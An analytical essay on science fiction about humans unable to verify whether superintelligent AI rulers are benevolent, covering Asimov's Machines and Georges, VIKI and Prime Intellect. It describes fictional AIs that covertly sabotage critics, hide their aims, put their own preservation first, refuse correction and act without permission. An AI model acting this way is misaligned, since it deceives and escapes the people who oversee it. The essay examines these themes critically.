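# Fiction about humans who cannot tell whether their AI rulers are benevolent

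## The doubt at the centre of these stories

Science fiction has a small tradition of stories in which machines far cleverer than people govern humanity and keep it comfortable. Famine and war have ended, and in some stories so has death. A character then asks whether the machines mean well, and finds that humanity's comfort is not enough to answer the question.

Good care does not settle whether a ruler is benevolent, because two different kinds of ruler could provide it. A benevolent steward governs people for their own good, as they would judge it if they were well informed. A keeper looks after people for some purpose of its own and manages what they believe about it. A keeper need not be cruel. If its purpose requires a large, healthy, placid population, it will feed and house people well, and to them this may look just like stewardship. Detectability is the question of whether the ruled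 could observe anything that would distinguish the two.

The doubt comes in three forms. One is doubt about motive, or not knowing what the ruler is aiming at. In Isaac Asimov's *I, Robot* (1950), a book of linked stories, Grace Weston wants to get rid of her small daughter's robot nursemaid because nobody knows what it may be thinking. Her husband points out that the robot has behaved well for two years, but his main argument is that its makers built it to be faithful, a safety rule at the base of its mind forbids harm, and an engineer overhauls it twice a year.

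Doubt about conduct is uncertainty about what the ruler is doing. In "The Evitable Conflict", the last story in the same book, the head of the world government has a list of problems that should not occur under perfect economic management, including twenty thousand tons of surplus steel and a canal two months behind schedule. He cannot tell whether the machines in charge made mistakes, somebody disobeyed them, or they caused the problems on purpose.

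People can know what an AI ruler intends and does and still be unsure whether life under it is good. In Roger Williams's *The Metamorphosis of Prime Intellect*, this doubt belongs to Caroline, whom a machine has rescued from her deathbed and made immortal. She tells the machine that being human requires something to fight or work for, and that people who get everything for nothing can only mark time.

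Different evidence is relevant to each of these doubts. Blueprints and inspections help people judge the ruler's motive, at least while somebody can read the blueprints. A complete and accurate log of the ruler's acts would end doubt about its conduct. Neither would resolve Caroline's complaint, which isn't about missing information.

### The four works

Four works explore the situation at length, and they do not all stage the same doubt.

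Asimov published "The Evitable Conflict" in a magazine in June 1950 and in *I, Robot* the same year. It is set in 2052, when four giant computers called the Machines direct the world's economy. The story is mostly a conversation between Stephen Byerley, the World Co-ordinator, and Susan Calvin, a specialist in robot psychology. Byerley at first doubts the Machines' conduct, but because no human can check their workings any more, he cannot help doubting their motive too.

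Roger Williams wrote *The Metamorphosis of Prime Intellect* in 1994 and later put it on the web. In the novel, a programmer named Lawrence builds a computer, Prime Intellect, on rules taken from Asimov's fiction, and it gains control over matter and abolishes death. The characters know what Prime Intellect is for, but Lawrence doubts its conduct because it won't tell him anything about how it remade the world. Another character, Caroline, doubts whether life in that world is worth living.

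*Friendship is Optimal* (2012) is fan fiction by the pseudonymous writer Iceman, based on the children's cartoon *My Little Pony: Friendship Is Magic*. According to the summary on TV Tropes, a fan-written encyclopedia of fiction, the toy company Hasbro commissions an online game, and the studio builds an AI called CelestAI, modelled on the cartoon's Princess Celestia. CelestAI's one basic drive is to satisfy everybody's values through friendship and ponies, and it acts only with people's consent. Since its aim is clear, most of the argument is about whether the world it creates is a good one. The essayist Gwern Branwen reports in *MLP* that readers split about evenly over whether the story depicts a utopia or a horrifying dystopia. He says the typical reaction was that CelestAI's world would be hell but still better than ours.

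The Culture books, nine novels and a collection of stories by the Scottish writer Iain M. Banks, appeared between 1987 and 2012. They describe a rich interstellar civilisation in which superintelligent machines, called Minds, run the ships and habitats and make most of the large decisions. Banks writes about many rulers, while the other three authors write about one, or a handful acting as one. All three doubts appear in the series, and outsiders often voice them. For example, the protagonist of the first novel, *Consider Phlebas*, fights against the Culture because he objects to a society that machines run.

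### The Three Laws and uploading

Two inventions recur in these books. The first is Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, which the manufacturers build into the brain of every robot. In order of priority:

1. A robot may not harm a human being, or let one come to harm by failing to act.
2. A robot must obey human orders, unless obeying would break the First Law.
3. A robot must protect its own existence, unless doing so would break the First or Second Law.

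The ranking is less strict than it looks. In "Runaround", another story in *I, Robot*, Asimov treats the Laws as pressures of varying strength. Two engineers on Mercury casually order a robot called Speedy to fetch selenium, without mentioning that their lives depend on it, so the push from the Second Law is weak. Speedy's makers have strengthened its Third Law because it is an expensive model. A gas near the selenium pool attacks iron. Speedy runs in circles around the pool at the distance where the two pressures balance, reciting Gilbert and Sullivan.

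One of the engineers works this out from the Laws and a few facts about the site. He then breaks the deadlock by putting himself in mortal danger, which brings in the First Law at full strength. People can still understand Speedy, but not from the Laws alone. The engineer also needs to know how strongly each Law is influencing the robot and what it considers dangerous, which become hard to find out once the robot is cleverer than the engineer.

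Williams uses the Laws unchanged, whereas Calvin's reasoning in "The Evitable Conflict" depends on a widened First Law that protects humanity as a whole and allows a little harm to individuals for its sake.

The other invention is uploading, which means copying a person's mind into a computer. In fiction, this usually involves recording the brain in enough detail to reproduce what it does, running the result as software, and disposing of the body. Philosophers disagree about whether the program would be the same person or only a replica with the same memories. For anyone who doubts a ruler, the more practical problem is that uploading can make the ruler harder to check. A citizen with a body can at least look at a sky that the ruler did not make, but an uploaded citizen perceives only what the computer supplies. If the ruler runs the computer, everything the citizen observes comes through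 the ruler.

CelestAI's rule depends on uploading. In Williams's novel, the whole population similarly ends up living in worlds that Prime Intellect computes for them. Citizens of the Culture can store copies of their minds as insurance against death.

### What the characters know and what the reader knows

A novelist can tell readers what the machine is thinking, but the characters have no access to that narration. Readers can easily forget this when judging whether the characters should have trusted their rulers.

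At first, Williams's narrator reports Prime Intellect's thoughts as directly as anyone else's. The reader learns that it feels curiosity but no greed, envy or fear, and that it is enlarging itself to keep one dying woman alive. Lawrence, its maker, has to infer part of this from a diagnostic display and the presence of a hospital nearby. Two officials who have come to get the machine shut down see only a park filling with floating metal boxes, so it's no surprise that they are more frightened than Lawrence or the reader.

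The last chapter follows only the humans. Lawrence and Caroline wake in an empty wilderness after the machine has apparently collapsed, and Lawrence concludes from physical details that this is the real Earth. The narrator doesn't contradict him, so readers tend to believe him. But in *Prime Intellect and the Singularity*, a later commentary on the novel, Williams raises the possibility that the two might wake up again in the machine's world in a chapter he never wrote. The wilderness would then have been Prime Intellect's latest attempt to keep people happy, and readers would have been no better able than Lawrence to tell.

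In Asimov's "The Evitable Conflict", the narrator never shows a Machine's inner workings, so the reader knows no more about them than the characters do. The reader has only Calvin's theory that the Machines are arranging the odd events on purpose, for humanity's good. When she introduces the episode to a reporter years later, she says that this was when she found out all the truth. But when Byerley objects during the conversation itself that she is guessing, she agrees, though she says the guess is based on a lifetime's experience of robots. Nothing later in the story confirms her theory.

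People retelling the story easily turn this guess into fact. A Deseret News summary from March 2026 introduces the theory with "she argues", but the next sentence states as fact that the Machines gave out bad instructions to weaken their opponents. Asimov may well have meant this, but Byerley, who has to decide what to do, does not know it.

### How much an observation can tell

Suppose a citizen has no narrator to consult and can judge the ruler only by its behaviour. Probability theory measures the strength of this evidence with the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of seeing the behaviour if the ruler is a steward divided by the probability of seeing it if the ruler is a keeper. The citizen multiplies the prior odds that the ruler is a steward by this ratio to get the updated odds. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, and the further the ratio is from 1, in either direction,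 the stronger the evidence.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a steward would be kind on 99% of occasions and a keeper on 95%, since a keeper usually has reason to be kind too. One kind act then has a likelihood ratio of 0.99 ÷ 0.95, or about 1.04. A citizen who thought the two equally likely would move from 50% to 51% confidence that the ruler is a steward.

Twenty such acts, if they are independent, multiply the odds that the rulers are benevolent by 1.042 to the twentieth power, or about 2.3. That raises the citizen's confidence from 50% to about 70%, which is still a weak basis for giving the rulers control of the world.

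An unkind act is much stronger evidence than a kind one. On the same numbers, a steward acts unkindly 1% of the time and a keeper 5%, a ratio of 0.2, so a single unkind act cancels about thirty-nine kind ones. The citizen should therefore watch for lapses, but a competent keeper will try to prevent them. If it acts kindly 98.9% of the time, twenty independent kind acts give a ratio of only 1.02.

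Independence is itself a generous assumption, because acts that follow from one plan are not independent. If a keeper decides once whether to treat people well, with a 95% chance that it will, and then sticks to the decision, choosing kindness makes all twenty kind acts certain. If a steward decides the same way, with a 99% chance of choosing kindness, the ratio for all twenty acts is 0.99 ÷ 0.95, or about 1.04. That is the same ratio as for a single act, so even a thousand years of further good treatment would add no evidence.

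The calculation also compares only two kinds of ruler, and a machine may be neither. Prime Intellect has no hidden goal and sincerely tries to prevent harm, but it has a poor idea of what harm is. The ratio doesn't help with doubt about worth either, where the citizen already knows what the ruler wants and does.

A doubter would like one observation that a steward would produce and a keeper could not. Asimov shows how such a test can go wrong in "Evidence", the story before "The Evitable Conflict", though the question there is whether Stephen Byerley, a politician then running for mayor, is secretly a robot. Byerley punches a heckler in public. Because robots cannot strike human beings, the chance of a robot throwing that punch looks like zero, and the likelihood ratio in favour of "human" looks enormous.

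Afterwards Byerley admits to Calvin that his own staff spread the story that he could not hit a man, so that somebody would provoke him. Calvin then points out that a robot could have thrown the punch only if the heckler was a robot too. So the chance that a robot candidate would throw the punch is the chance that a clever one would think of staging it, which is well above zero. Calvin believes Byerley was a robot, but nobody can check because he had his body atomised when he died. Byerley, the official who later worries about the Machines, may therefore have been a machine himself.

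Lawrence's evidence in the wilderness has the same weakness. He notices a ring of light in the shadow of a tree, where sunlight bends around the edge of a leaf. Prime Intellect's simulated sunlight leaves this effect out unless someone asks for it, so Lawrence concludes that the sun is real. The ring would be good evidence against a simulation that nobody had adjusted for him, but a machine trying to convince him that he was on Earth would have included it.

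## Asimov's "The Evitable Conflict": rulers that decline to explain themselves

Stephen Byerley, the World Co-ordinator, has only a few disappointing production reports as evidence about the Machines. World Steel has a surplus, the Mexican Canal is behind schedule, the mercury mines at Almaden in Spain have produced too little since spring, and a hydroponics plant at Tientsin in China, which grows yeast for food, is laying off workers. He admits to Susan Calvin, the robot psychologist, that none of this is serious in itself. The surplus steel would meet no more than a few days of world demand.

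Byerley worries because errors like these should not happen. In a long speech, he explains why they matter. Europeans fought over dynasties, then religion, then colonies, and in the twentieth century people fought over economic systems. Each time the war seemed inevitable, the fighting settled nothing, and the quarrel faded once the world had changed. Atomic weapons made it unlikely that humanity would survive another such war. The Machines ended the cycle by running the economy so well that they left little to fight over. People follow the Machines' directions voluntarily because they believe those directions are the best available, and Byerley thinks the wars would come back if they stopped believing it.

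Byerley wants to know whether the Machines are sound, and he wants the public to go on trusting them. These aims could conflict, so he investigates quietly. He first consults the company that built the Machines, then tours the world's four Regions, each of which has its own Machine and Vice-Co-ordinator.

### The errors and the people near them

None of the Vice-Co-ordinators is alarmed. Ching Hso-lin, who runs the Eastern Region from Shanghai, says that waste from mismatched supply and demand was just under 0.1 percent of turnover in the past year. Byerley points out that it was nearer 0.001 percent in the Machines' early days, so it has risen almost a hundredfold. Ching replies that the yeast industry has grown twentyfold in a decade, and that imperfections increase with complexity.

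Growth alone can't explain the rise, because the figure is already a share of turnover. An industry twenty times as large and equally well run would waste twenty times as much yeast, so the percentage would stay the same. Ching's explanation works only if waste grows faster than output. Suppose waste comes from pairs of products competing for the same ingredient. Twenty times as many products make about four hundred times as many pairs, so waste per unit of output rises about twentyfold, which is less than the hundredfold rise he has to explain. If waste comes from clashes among three products at once, the same reasoning gives about four hundredfold, which is more than enough. Ching doesn't do this calculation, and Byerley doesn't ask for it. A sincere Machine with a harder job could have produced the hundredfold rise, even though the rise sounds damning.

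Ching then describes an incident that puzzles him. Rama Vrasayana managed a plant that extracted iodine from brine. A competitor with a better process opened in the same city, and Vrasayana's plant went into receivership. Preventing such failures is one of the Machine's main jobs, yet it allowed the new plant and never warned Vrasayana to modernise or merge. He now works as an engineer for his competitor, with less pay and responsibility.

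In the Tropic Region, Lincoln Ngoma blames the canal's delay on a cave-in. The engineer in charge, Francisco Villafranca, had used figures that didn't account for the effect of heavy rain on the sides of the cut. When officials ran his data through the Machine again, it gave a different answer from the one he had used. Villafranca insisted that the Machine's first answer had been different and that he had followed it faithfully, then resigned. Ngoma assumes he was making excuses.

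Villafranca's claim is the easiest thing in the story to check, because an independently kept copy of the Machine's original answer would show who was telling the truth. Nobody looks for one, and Ngoma can't find his own papers on the case.

Madame Szegeczowska, in Geneva, suspects that the company running the Almaden mines never consulted the Machine, although its directors say they did. She expects things to improve, because the company is selling the mines to a group of Spaniards.

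Byerley notices that Vrasayana and Villafranca both belong to the Society for Humanity, a small association of powerful people who resent taking orders from the Machines. Five directors of World Steel and at least one of the men involved at Almaden are also members.

Some of these links are better evidence than others. If one senior executive in twenty belonged to the Society, and twenty executives were involved in the Almaden business, the chance of finding at least one member among them would be about 64% by chance alone. Villafranca and Vrasayana are harder to dismiss, because each was the one person in charge. Five directors on one board would also be unlikely by chance. But Byerley starts from the failures and looks for members. He never counts the members whose businesses are doing well, and nobody connects the Tientsin layoffs with the Society.

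### Byerley rules out the ordinary explanations

The simplest theory is that the Machines have made mistakes. Before his tour, Byerley asked Vincent Silver, research director at the company that built them, to have his staff check. Silver said that no human could. A team of mathematicians had spent years designing one artificial brain, then used it to design a more complicated one, and so on. The Machines are the result of ten such steps, so engineers can no longer overhaul them the way they could the Westons' robot nursemaid.

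Silver is still certain that the Machines contain no errors, because they correct themselves, but he can't inspect them, so he is relying on theory. The First Law, which forbids robots to harm people, raises the same problem. Humans put it into the first brain, but after that each brain had to help put it into the next. If each step had a 99% chance of preserving the law intact, the law would have about a 90% chance of surviving all ten steps. The 99% is invented, and the true figure might be much higher, but Silver can't measure it.

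Byerley and Silver also asked a Machine to explain itself. They gave it the original data on steel, its own answer and what had actually happened, and it replied, "The matter admits of no explanation." Silver thought of two possible reasons. The Machine might not have had enough data, which he considered unlikely, or the First Law might have prevented it from admitting that it could answer a question whose data implied that it could harm somebody.

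Byerley then suspects that the Machines are getting false data, so he tours the Regions. But Hiram Mackenzie, the Vice-Co-ordinator in Ottawa, tells him that lying to a Machine wouldn't work. If someone told it that the average July temperature in Iowa was 57 degrees Fahrenheit (about 14 Celsius), it would refuse to answer because the figure contradicts its other data. To fool it, a saboteur would need many subtly false data that were consistent with each other, and Mackenzie thinks no human could produce them.

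He adds that humans, too, can test data only for consistency. He means this to be reassuring, but it also implies that a Machine could deceive people by giving them a false but consistent picture. The Machines could do this much more easily than any saboteur, because nobody else can keep track of the whole world's data.

Mackenzie and Ngoma also supply a more mundane explanation for the errors, the Machine's lack of information. Mackenzie describes cotton buyers, who grade a bale by pulling out a tuft, feeling it and touching it with their tongues. They can't say exactly what they are testing for, so nobody can turn their knowledge into data for the Machine. Ngoma remembers a labour shortage in Mexico that the Machine failed to predict because its data didn't show how few women lived nearby. Gaps like these would make even an honest, working Machine give imperfect answers, which could account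 for some of the errors Byerley is investigating. He instead treats both accounts as more evidence that his officials are complacent. Because he leaves missing information off his list of possible explanations, his process of elimination could miss the true one.

Byerley concludes that the Machines are giving correct answers and that members of the Society for Humanity are ignoring those answers to ruin public confidence in the Machines. He plans to outlaw the Society, remove its members from responsible posts and require everyone in executive or technical jobs to swear that they don't belong to it. He knows that people would lose some civil liberties.

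### Why disobedience might not matter

Calvin tells Byerley that his plan will fail because he has misunderstood the situation. Whenever an executive departs from the Machine's directions, that becomes part of the data for the next problem. The Machine learns how far and in which direction the executive tends to stray, and adjusts its instructions so that the disobedience produces the result it intended.

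A steel executive who dislikes the Machines might always deliver 90% of what they order. When the world needs 90 tons, the Machine orders 100, and he makes 90 and thinks he has defied it. In general, if he delivers a fraction *f* of every order, the Machine orders *D* ÷ *f* to get a quantity *D*.

The Machine's correction works only if the executive disobeys predictably. If he delivers anywhere from 80% to 100% of an order at random, an order for 100 tons will bring in 90 on average, but it could bring in as few as 80 or as many as 100. The Machine can correct for the average shortfall but not for the variation. The correction can also fail if he suddenly starts obeying, because he will then deliver all 100 tons, leaving a surplus of 10. World Steel has a surplus, and neither Byerley nor Calvin considers that its directors might have caused it by following the Machine's instructions.

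Calvin assumes that the Machines can predict people too well for disobedience to cause the errors. If she is right, Byerley's last theory fails.

If she is right, the Machines' orders have also become much less informative. An order for 100 tons would normally suggest that the Machine thinks the world needs 100 tons, but now the Machine chooses the number for its effect on the person who will read it. To work out the Machines' aims from their orders, people would have to know what the Machines expected each recipient to do, and only the Machines know that. The Machine in this example only wants the right amount of steel, but its subjects have still lost a way of learning its aims.

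### A First Law for humanity

Calvin herself thinks nothing has gone wrong. The Machines work for everybody rather than for any one person, so she believes their First Law has become "No Machine may harm humanity; or, through inaction, allow humanity to come to harm."

Calvin works out the rest by questioning Byerley. She reasons that economic disruption harms humanity most, and that destroying the Machines is the most likely way to cause it. The Machines must therefore preserve themselves first, for humanity's sake. Because the Society threatens them, they are making small, deliberate errors that cost its members their influence. Vrasayana loses his plant, Villafranca loses his canal, the Almaden company sells its mines, and the World Steel directors are losing control of the industry. Calvin says that a Machine can't do more than minimal harm to any individual, and does even that only to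 save a greater number.

On Calvin's reading, self-preservation moves from last to first among the Three Laws, because whatever threatens the Machines threatens humanity. The duty to obey also weakens. When Byerley asked a direct question, the Machine declined to answer, and Calvin thinks it did so because the answer would have done harm. The widened First Law can override both of the others whenever the Machines judge that humanity would benefit.

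Susan Calvin's interpretation of the Machine's reply is strained. She says it did not claim that there was no explanation, only that it was not going to admit any. But saying that a matter "admits of" no explanation normally means that none is possible, which is the reading she rejects.

Calvin has good reason to expect evasion. In "Liar!", an earlier story in the book, a mind-reading robot tells people comforting lies because it thinks that hurting their feelings would break the First Law. It tells Calvin that the colleague she loves also loves her, so she knows from painful experience that a robot can lie out of kindness. Byerley could reasonably draw the gloomier lesson that if kind robots tell people what they want to hear, nobody can learn much from a robot's reassurances.

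Calvin believes the Machines don't reveal that they are in charge because knowing it would make people unhappy and hurt their pride. But she has worked this out in one evening and told Byerley, who is horrified. If the Machines understand human psychology as well as she thinks, they either failed to foresee this conversation or decided that upsetting the head of the world government was acceptable.

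### Testing Calvin's theory

Calvin says she is guessing, but she makes one prediction that Byerley could test. She predicts that he will run into trouble at every step if he tries to ban the Society, though the story ends before he tries.

Suppose he had tried to impose the ban and failed. A benevolent steward might block it to spare people a purge, while a keeper might block it to stop human officials from deciding who runs the steel industry. If both were equally likely to interfere, the failure would not help us tell which kind of ruler the Machines are. It would be some evidence that they interfere without being asked, although a law that threw powerful industrialists out of their jobs could easily fail without the Machines' involvement.

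Waiting to see how things turn out wouldn't help people much either in judging whether the Machines are benevolent. Calvin says the best future for humanity might be agrarian, completely urban, divided into castes, or anarchic. She thinks people can't know which and would resist an unfamiliar future out of prejudice, so the Machines should take them there without telling them. If most people belonged to a hereditary lower caste a century later, Byerley might take this as proof that the Machines were never benevolent, but Calvin has already allowed that a caste society might be best. If benevolent Machines might do almost anything, very little that the Machines did could show that they weren't benevolent.

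Susan Calvin trusts the Machines' motive because of the First Law, yet on her theory they have reinterpreted that law to protect humanity rather than each person. People can often see whether somebody has been hurt, but only the Machines can calculate what is good for humanity. Her assurance that they do only "minimal" harm offers limited comfort, because the harm only has to be small compared with what it prevents. By that standard, both a lost job and a prison camp would count as minimal if they prevented a world war.

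The harm the Machines have already done may be worse than Calvin suggests. If she is right about the canal, a Machine deliberately gave an engineer a bad answer and caused a cave-in. Ngoma recalls that nobody died, but Calvin never asks how the Machine could have been sure that nobody would.

The Machines are also pushing the Society's members out of their jobs, and these are the people with the strongest motive to investigate the Machines. Byerley protests that, if Calvin's theory is correct, the Society is right and humanity has lost any say in its own future. Calvin doesn't dispute that humanity has no say now, and replies that it never really had one. If she is right, the members are losing their jobs for having understood the situation.

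### The best case for trusting the Machines

Much still supports Calvin's view. The Machines are gentler than Byerley. They control the whole economy and could have left Vrasayana destitute, but he has a respectable job and his old workers found employment easily. Byerley wants to ban an organisation and impose a loyalty oath. A keeper trying to avoid attention would also be gentle, so the Machines' gentleness is not strong evidence that they are benevolent, but it is probably some evidence.

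Calvin can also argue from how the Machines came to exist. People built them to be helpful, around a law against doing harm, and she has spent about half a century predicting what robots will do from the Three Laws, so she starts out thinking the Machines are very likely stewards. Byerley starts out less confident because nobody has been able to check the Machines' brains since humans stopped designing them. More reports about steel and mercury won't make the two agree, because they differ mostly in their starting assumptions, and weak evidence shouldn't move a sensible person far from those.

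Calvin's odds may be too generous. In "Evidence" she says that she likes robots considerably better than human beings and that a robot would make the best possible civil executive. The Three Laws are also less fixed than she implies, since in "Little Lost Robot", another story in *I, Robot*, her own company builds robots with only half of the First Law.

Calvin's reply that humanity never controlled its future is one of her better arguments. People have always been subject to climate, war and economic forces they did not understand. If Machines that understand those forces and wish people well have taken their place, people have lost less than Byerley thinks. But people gained some control over nature because it did not adapt to their efforts. A drought does not change when farmers dig a well, whereas the Machines, on Calvin's account, can anticipate resistance and adjust to it. That is fine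 if the Machines are benevolent, but if they aren't, people would be worse off than they were with droughts.

Finally, Byerley may not have a better option. When he asks how humanity can take a chance on Calvin being right, she answers that it must. He believes that abandoning the Machines would bring back war, this time with atomic weapons. Even if he thought there was only a 60% chance that they were benevolent, he should probably leave them running, provided that a comfortable life under a keeper would be better than nuclear war. An EBSCO reference article describes the Machines as making human conflicts avoidable while making themselves indispensable. Calvin's argument is a good reason to keep them, but it doesn't show that they are benevolent, because it would apply to any ruler that had made itself indispensable, whatever its motives.

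In the last lines Byerley calls the situation horrible and Calvin replies, "Perhaps how wonderful!" The retelling in Deseret News omits her "perhaps", but it is right that Asimov leaves readers to choose between the two reactions. The disagreement is now partly about values. Even if Calvin is right about everything the Machines want and have done, Byerley could still object to living under a government that decides humanity's future and won't discuss it, and no inspection of the Machines could show that he was wrong to object.

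### What Asimov did with the Machines later

Asimov returned to the Machines in "…That Thou Art Mindful of Him", first published in *The Magazine of Fantasy and Science Fiction* in May 1974, according to the science fiction catalogue site Worlds Without End. The story takes place more than a century after Calvin's death, and the Machines are gone. Keith Harriman, research director of the company that built them, explains that they solved the ecological problems threatening society and then phased themselves out. They had concluded that humanity would come to use them as a crutch, which would be a kind of harm.

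Harriman's account suggests that Calvin was right about the Machines' motive. Retirement is much better evidence of benevolence than kindness is, because a keeper that retired would have to give up whatever it was keeping people for. If half of all stewards would eventually step down and only one keeper in a hundred would, retirement favors stewardship by a likelihood ratio of 50. But this evidence arrives only after the Machines have given up power, and Byerley needed to decide whether to trust them while they still had it. Harriman also doesn't say how anybody knows the reasoning of Machines that disappeared long before.

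The Machines' retirement also shows how little the widened First Law determines. Calvin thought it required the Machines to preserve themselves above all, and told Byerley that only they were now inevitable. The Machines later concluded from the same concern about harming people that they had to retire. Harriman thinks this was a mistake because it strengthened humanity's fear of robots.

Most of the story follows the development of a different kind of ruler. The public won't accept robots on Earth, and the company is close to ruin. Harriman asks George Ten, a new model that can judge how much weight each person's orders deserve, to find a solution. He tells it to keep the project secret from every other human. George Ten asks for a colleague to check its reasoning and suggests another robot, because it might have to treat anything a human said as an order. Harriman gives it George Nine,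 an earlier robot of almost the same design.

The two Georges recommend tiny robot animals, with brains so simple and duties so narrow that they don't need the Three Laws. Harriman demonstrates a robot bird that catches only fruit flies. The government is delighted, and the company survives. Harriman expects people to get used to robot birds and worms and, in time, to accept robots that look like humans. He briefly remembers that the idea came from George Ten, but decides the robot deserves no more credit than a slide rule would.

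Left alone in storage, the Georges work out what counts as a human being. Their makers designed them to judge people by mind, character and knowledge, not appearance. By that standard, each George concludes that the other is the best human being it knows. The Three Laws therefore require them to protect and obey robots like themselves before ordinary people. George Ten suggested the robot animals to prepare for a society built on that priority, and the Georges have steered every consultation with Harriman towards it.

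The Georges fit the definition of a keeper because they help people for a purpose of their own and hide that purpose. They are also completely sincere, and nothing in their brains is broken. In a note to the story in *The Complete Robot* (1982), Asimov says that he kept strictly to the Three Laws and that the result is clearly a story about robots as a menace. Calvin's Machines read "a human being" in the First Law as "humanity", while the Georges keep the wording but change who counts as human. From the outside, each looks like a clever machine giving useful advice. Harriman was interested in whether the advice worked, which it did, but he might have learned more by asking George Ten whom it counted as human.

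In *Robots and Empire* (1985), set thousands of years later, Asimov gave Calvin's version of the First Law the name "Zeroth Law", because it comes before the First. Two robots, Daneel and Giskard, gradually persuade themselves that they must protect humanity even at the expense of individual people. Giskard then lets a human conspirator make the Earth slowly radioactive, hoping that this will drive people out to settle the galaxy. He can't be certain that it will be good for humanity, and the uncertainty destroys his brain. Giskard can read minds and means well, but he can't calculate humanity's good, as Calvin assumed the Machines could.

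The 2004 film *I, Robot* makes a similar ruler the villain. VIKI, the robot manufacturer's central computer, decides that people are too destructive to look after themselves and that the Three Laws require it to take over. It sends household robots to confine people to their homes, and some of the robots attack those who resist. VIKI's reasoning is close to what Calvin attributes to the Machines, and nobody in the film really refutes it. Sonny, a robot who is free to disregard the Laws, says he can see the logic but finds it too heartless. Once robots are enforcing a curfew, the human characters know enough about VIKI to fight it without refuting its reasoning, whereas Byerley's only evidence about the Machines is a late canal and some surplus steel.

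## "The Metamorphosis of Prime Intellect": a ruler whose rules are known

Lawrence, the programmer in Roger Williams's novel, has much of the information that Byerley lacked. He wrote Prime Intellect's rules, and for nearly six hundred years after it takes over the world, he can watch how it applies them. But he can't correct it, and he hides what he knows from almost everyone.

### The first test of the First Law

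Prime Intellect is the last in a series of computers that Lawrence builds around Asimov's Three Laws. An earlier one, Intellect 39, takes questions from the public. A reporter asks whom it would save if Lawrence were drowning half a mile offshore and a convicted murderer a quarter of a mile out. It chooses the murderer because it would be more likely to save him, though it would also consider whether he might kill again. Lawrence is proud that it worked out the principle without his help.

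Lawrence learns about such principles only afterwards. Much of the machine's mind is a table of associations that it writes as it goes along. He reads the table with a program called the Debugger, where he picks an entry and asks the computer what it means. So even when he looks inside the machine, he relies on its description of what is there.

The chip company ChipTec pays for Prime Intellect. Soon after Lawrence switches it on, a man with a rifle shoots at him in a television studio. Prime Intellect then refuses to appear on screen if Lawrence goes on stage, and still refuses when he threatens to order it to. Lawrence later decides that two military officials arranged the shooting to see whether the First Law worked.

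If he is right, the officials ran a good test, and Prime Intellect passed it by putting a man's safety above its maker's wishes. But at the time it could protect him only by refusing to show its face on a monitor. The officials learned that it would obey the First Law, but not what the First Law would require of a more powerful machine.

### From one patient to the whole human race

ChipTec's chips signal to one another faster than light. When the company threatens to dismantle Prime Intellect for being useless to the military, the machine studies the test data on these chips, corrects the physics in under a minute, and finds that it can use them to move matter. It lifts a briefcase off a table, then sends one of the officials back to his colleagues without asking him.

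Lawrence hurriedly tries to add three rules. The first makes it a serious violation of the First Law to alter a human being without permission. The second does the same for interpreting the contents of someone's mind to understand or predict what they will do, and Prime Intellect accepts both. The third would stop it from using technology to manipulate anyone's surroundings without permission. Prime Intellect rejects this rule because it conflicts with something the First Law is already making it do.

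In a nearby hospital, a nurse has given Caroline Hubert too much morphine, and her heart has stopped. She is 106 and full of tumours. The First Law forbids Prime Intellect to let her die through inaction, so it squeezes her heart, restores the electrical signals that make it beat, and removes the morphine molecule by molecule. It repairs her DNA and deletes the tumours. She is still frail, and it can't study the problem while keeping her alive, so it turns scrap silicon into a processor nearly ten times as powerful as itself and reads a medical encyclopaedia. It discovers that Caroline is simply old, and that old age will kill everybody else too unless somebody stops it.

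The same afternoon, Prime Intellect replaces every radioactive atom on the planet with a harmless one, mainly to get rid of nuclear weapons. It does this without asking anyone's permission, though it keeps the nuclear submarines powered and afloat. Later, in what the characters call the Change, it moves the human race into Cyberspace, a world it computes for them. People there can still get themselves killed, but Prime Intellect brings them back at once.

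Prime Intellect does all this without malice or a hidden plan. The crucial words in the First Law are "through inaction", which require it to prevent any harm it can. A machine that only had to avoid causing harm could have stayed in its warehouse and done nothing, but each new power gives Prime Intellect new duties, and those duties give it a reason to seek more power. Lawrence could have predicted this from the rule, but he never expected his machine to become powerful enough for it to matter.

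His one chance to stop it comes while it is still working on Caroline. He thinks tripping the circuit breakers in the basement would probably work, but he doesn't do it because he loves the machine and can't bring himself to kill it.

Even the rescue goes wrong, because Caroline's pain comes back when Prime Intellect removes the morphine. Prime Intellect knows that it must not let her die but does not yet realize that she is suffering.

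### What its maker can find out

After the Change, Lawrence lives alone on a small artificial planet. Its night sky displays part of Prime Intellect's mind, with stars for concepts and lines for the links between them. The First Law is the pole star. On an old television set he can also call up numbers called Action Potentials, which Williams has him explain to Caroline when she visits. Each of the Three Laws has its own:

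*Action Potential = impact of acting ÷ impact of not acting*

"Impact" here means roughly how badly the result would violate the Law. If acting would do 3 units of harm and not acting would do 4, the Action Potential is 0.75. Whenever the number falls below 1, Prime Intellect has to act.

Lawrence can therefore ask how close his ruler is to taking a particular action and get a numerical answer. But since the night it rescued Caroline, Prime Intellect has let him inspect its mind but not change it. It also doesn't tell him how it carried out the Change. It rewrote its own software at the time, and Lawrence doesn't know whether it did the job well.

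Lawrence once tricked Prime Intellect into displaying the Action Potential for showing him the new code, which was 1.065. Prime Intellect thinks showing him would be 6.5% worse than not showing him, and it considers both options very dangerous. This is more informative than the reply Byerley got from the Machines, because Lawrence knows the decision was close, but he still doesn't know what the machine is afraid of.

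Prime Intellect seems to withhold information from Lawrence rather than lie to him. But his readings come from a machine running software he has never seen, so he can't rule out that some are false. The best evidence that they are accurate comes only at the end of Prime Intellect's rule, when a reading falls below 1 and the AI immediately acts.

Prime Intellect is more relaxed about its hardware. Williams's *So what happend to the Transmigration?* includes a scene from an unfinished sequel where it shows a visitor its main processors, a lattice of silicon blocks bigger than the Earth–Moon system and twelve million light-years from home. It explains the layout and says that quite a few other people have seen the processors. The visitor learns how vast his ruler is, but not how it makes decisions.

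Lawrence is partly to blame for the public's ignorance. Anyone who wants to see him must first survive a puzzle he designed. In nearly two centuries, roughly 300,000 people have tried it, and eight have solved it. Five of them only wanted to beat the puzzle, and the other three were fans. Caroline gets around it by building a boat and travelling for 186 days to his island. When she asks him to show her how Prime Intellect works, he is stunned. He admits he has avoided company because he is afraid people will find out how badly he failed.

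### Four hundred other worlds

Caroline has come to accuse Lawrence of murder. At the time of the Change, about four hundred other worlds had life, and Prime Intellect shut them all down. Lawrence says they are only "inactive", but concedes they probably won't become active again.

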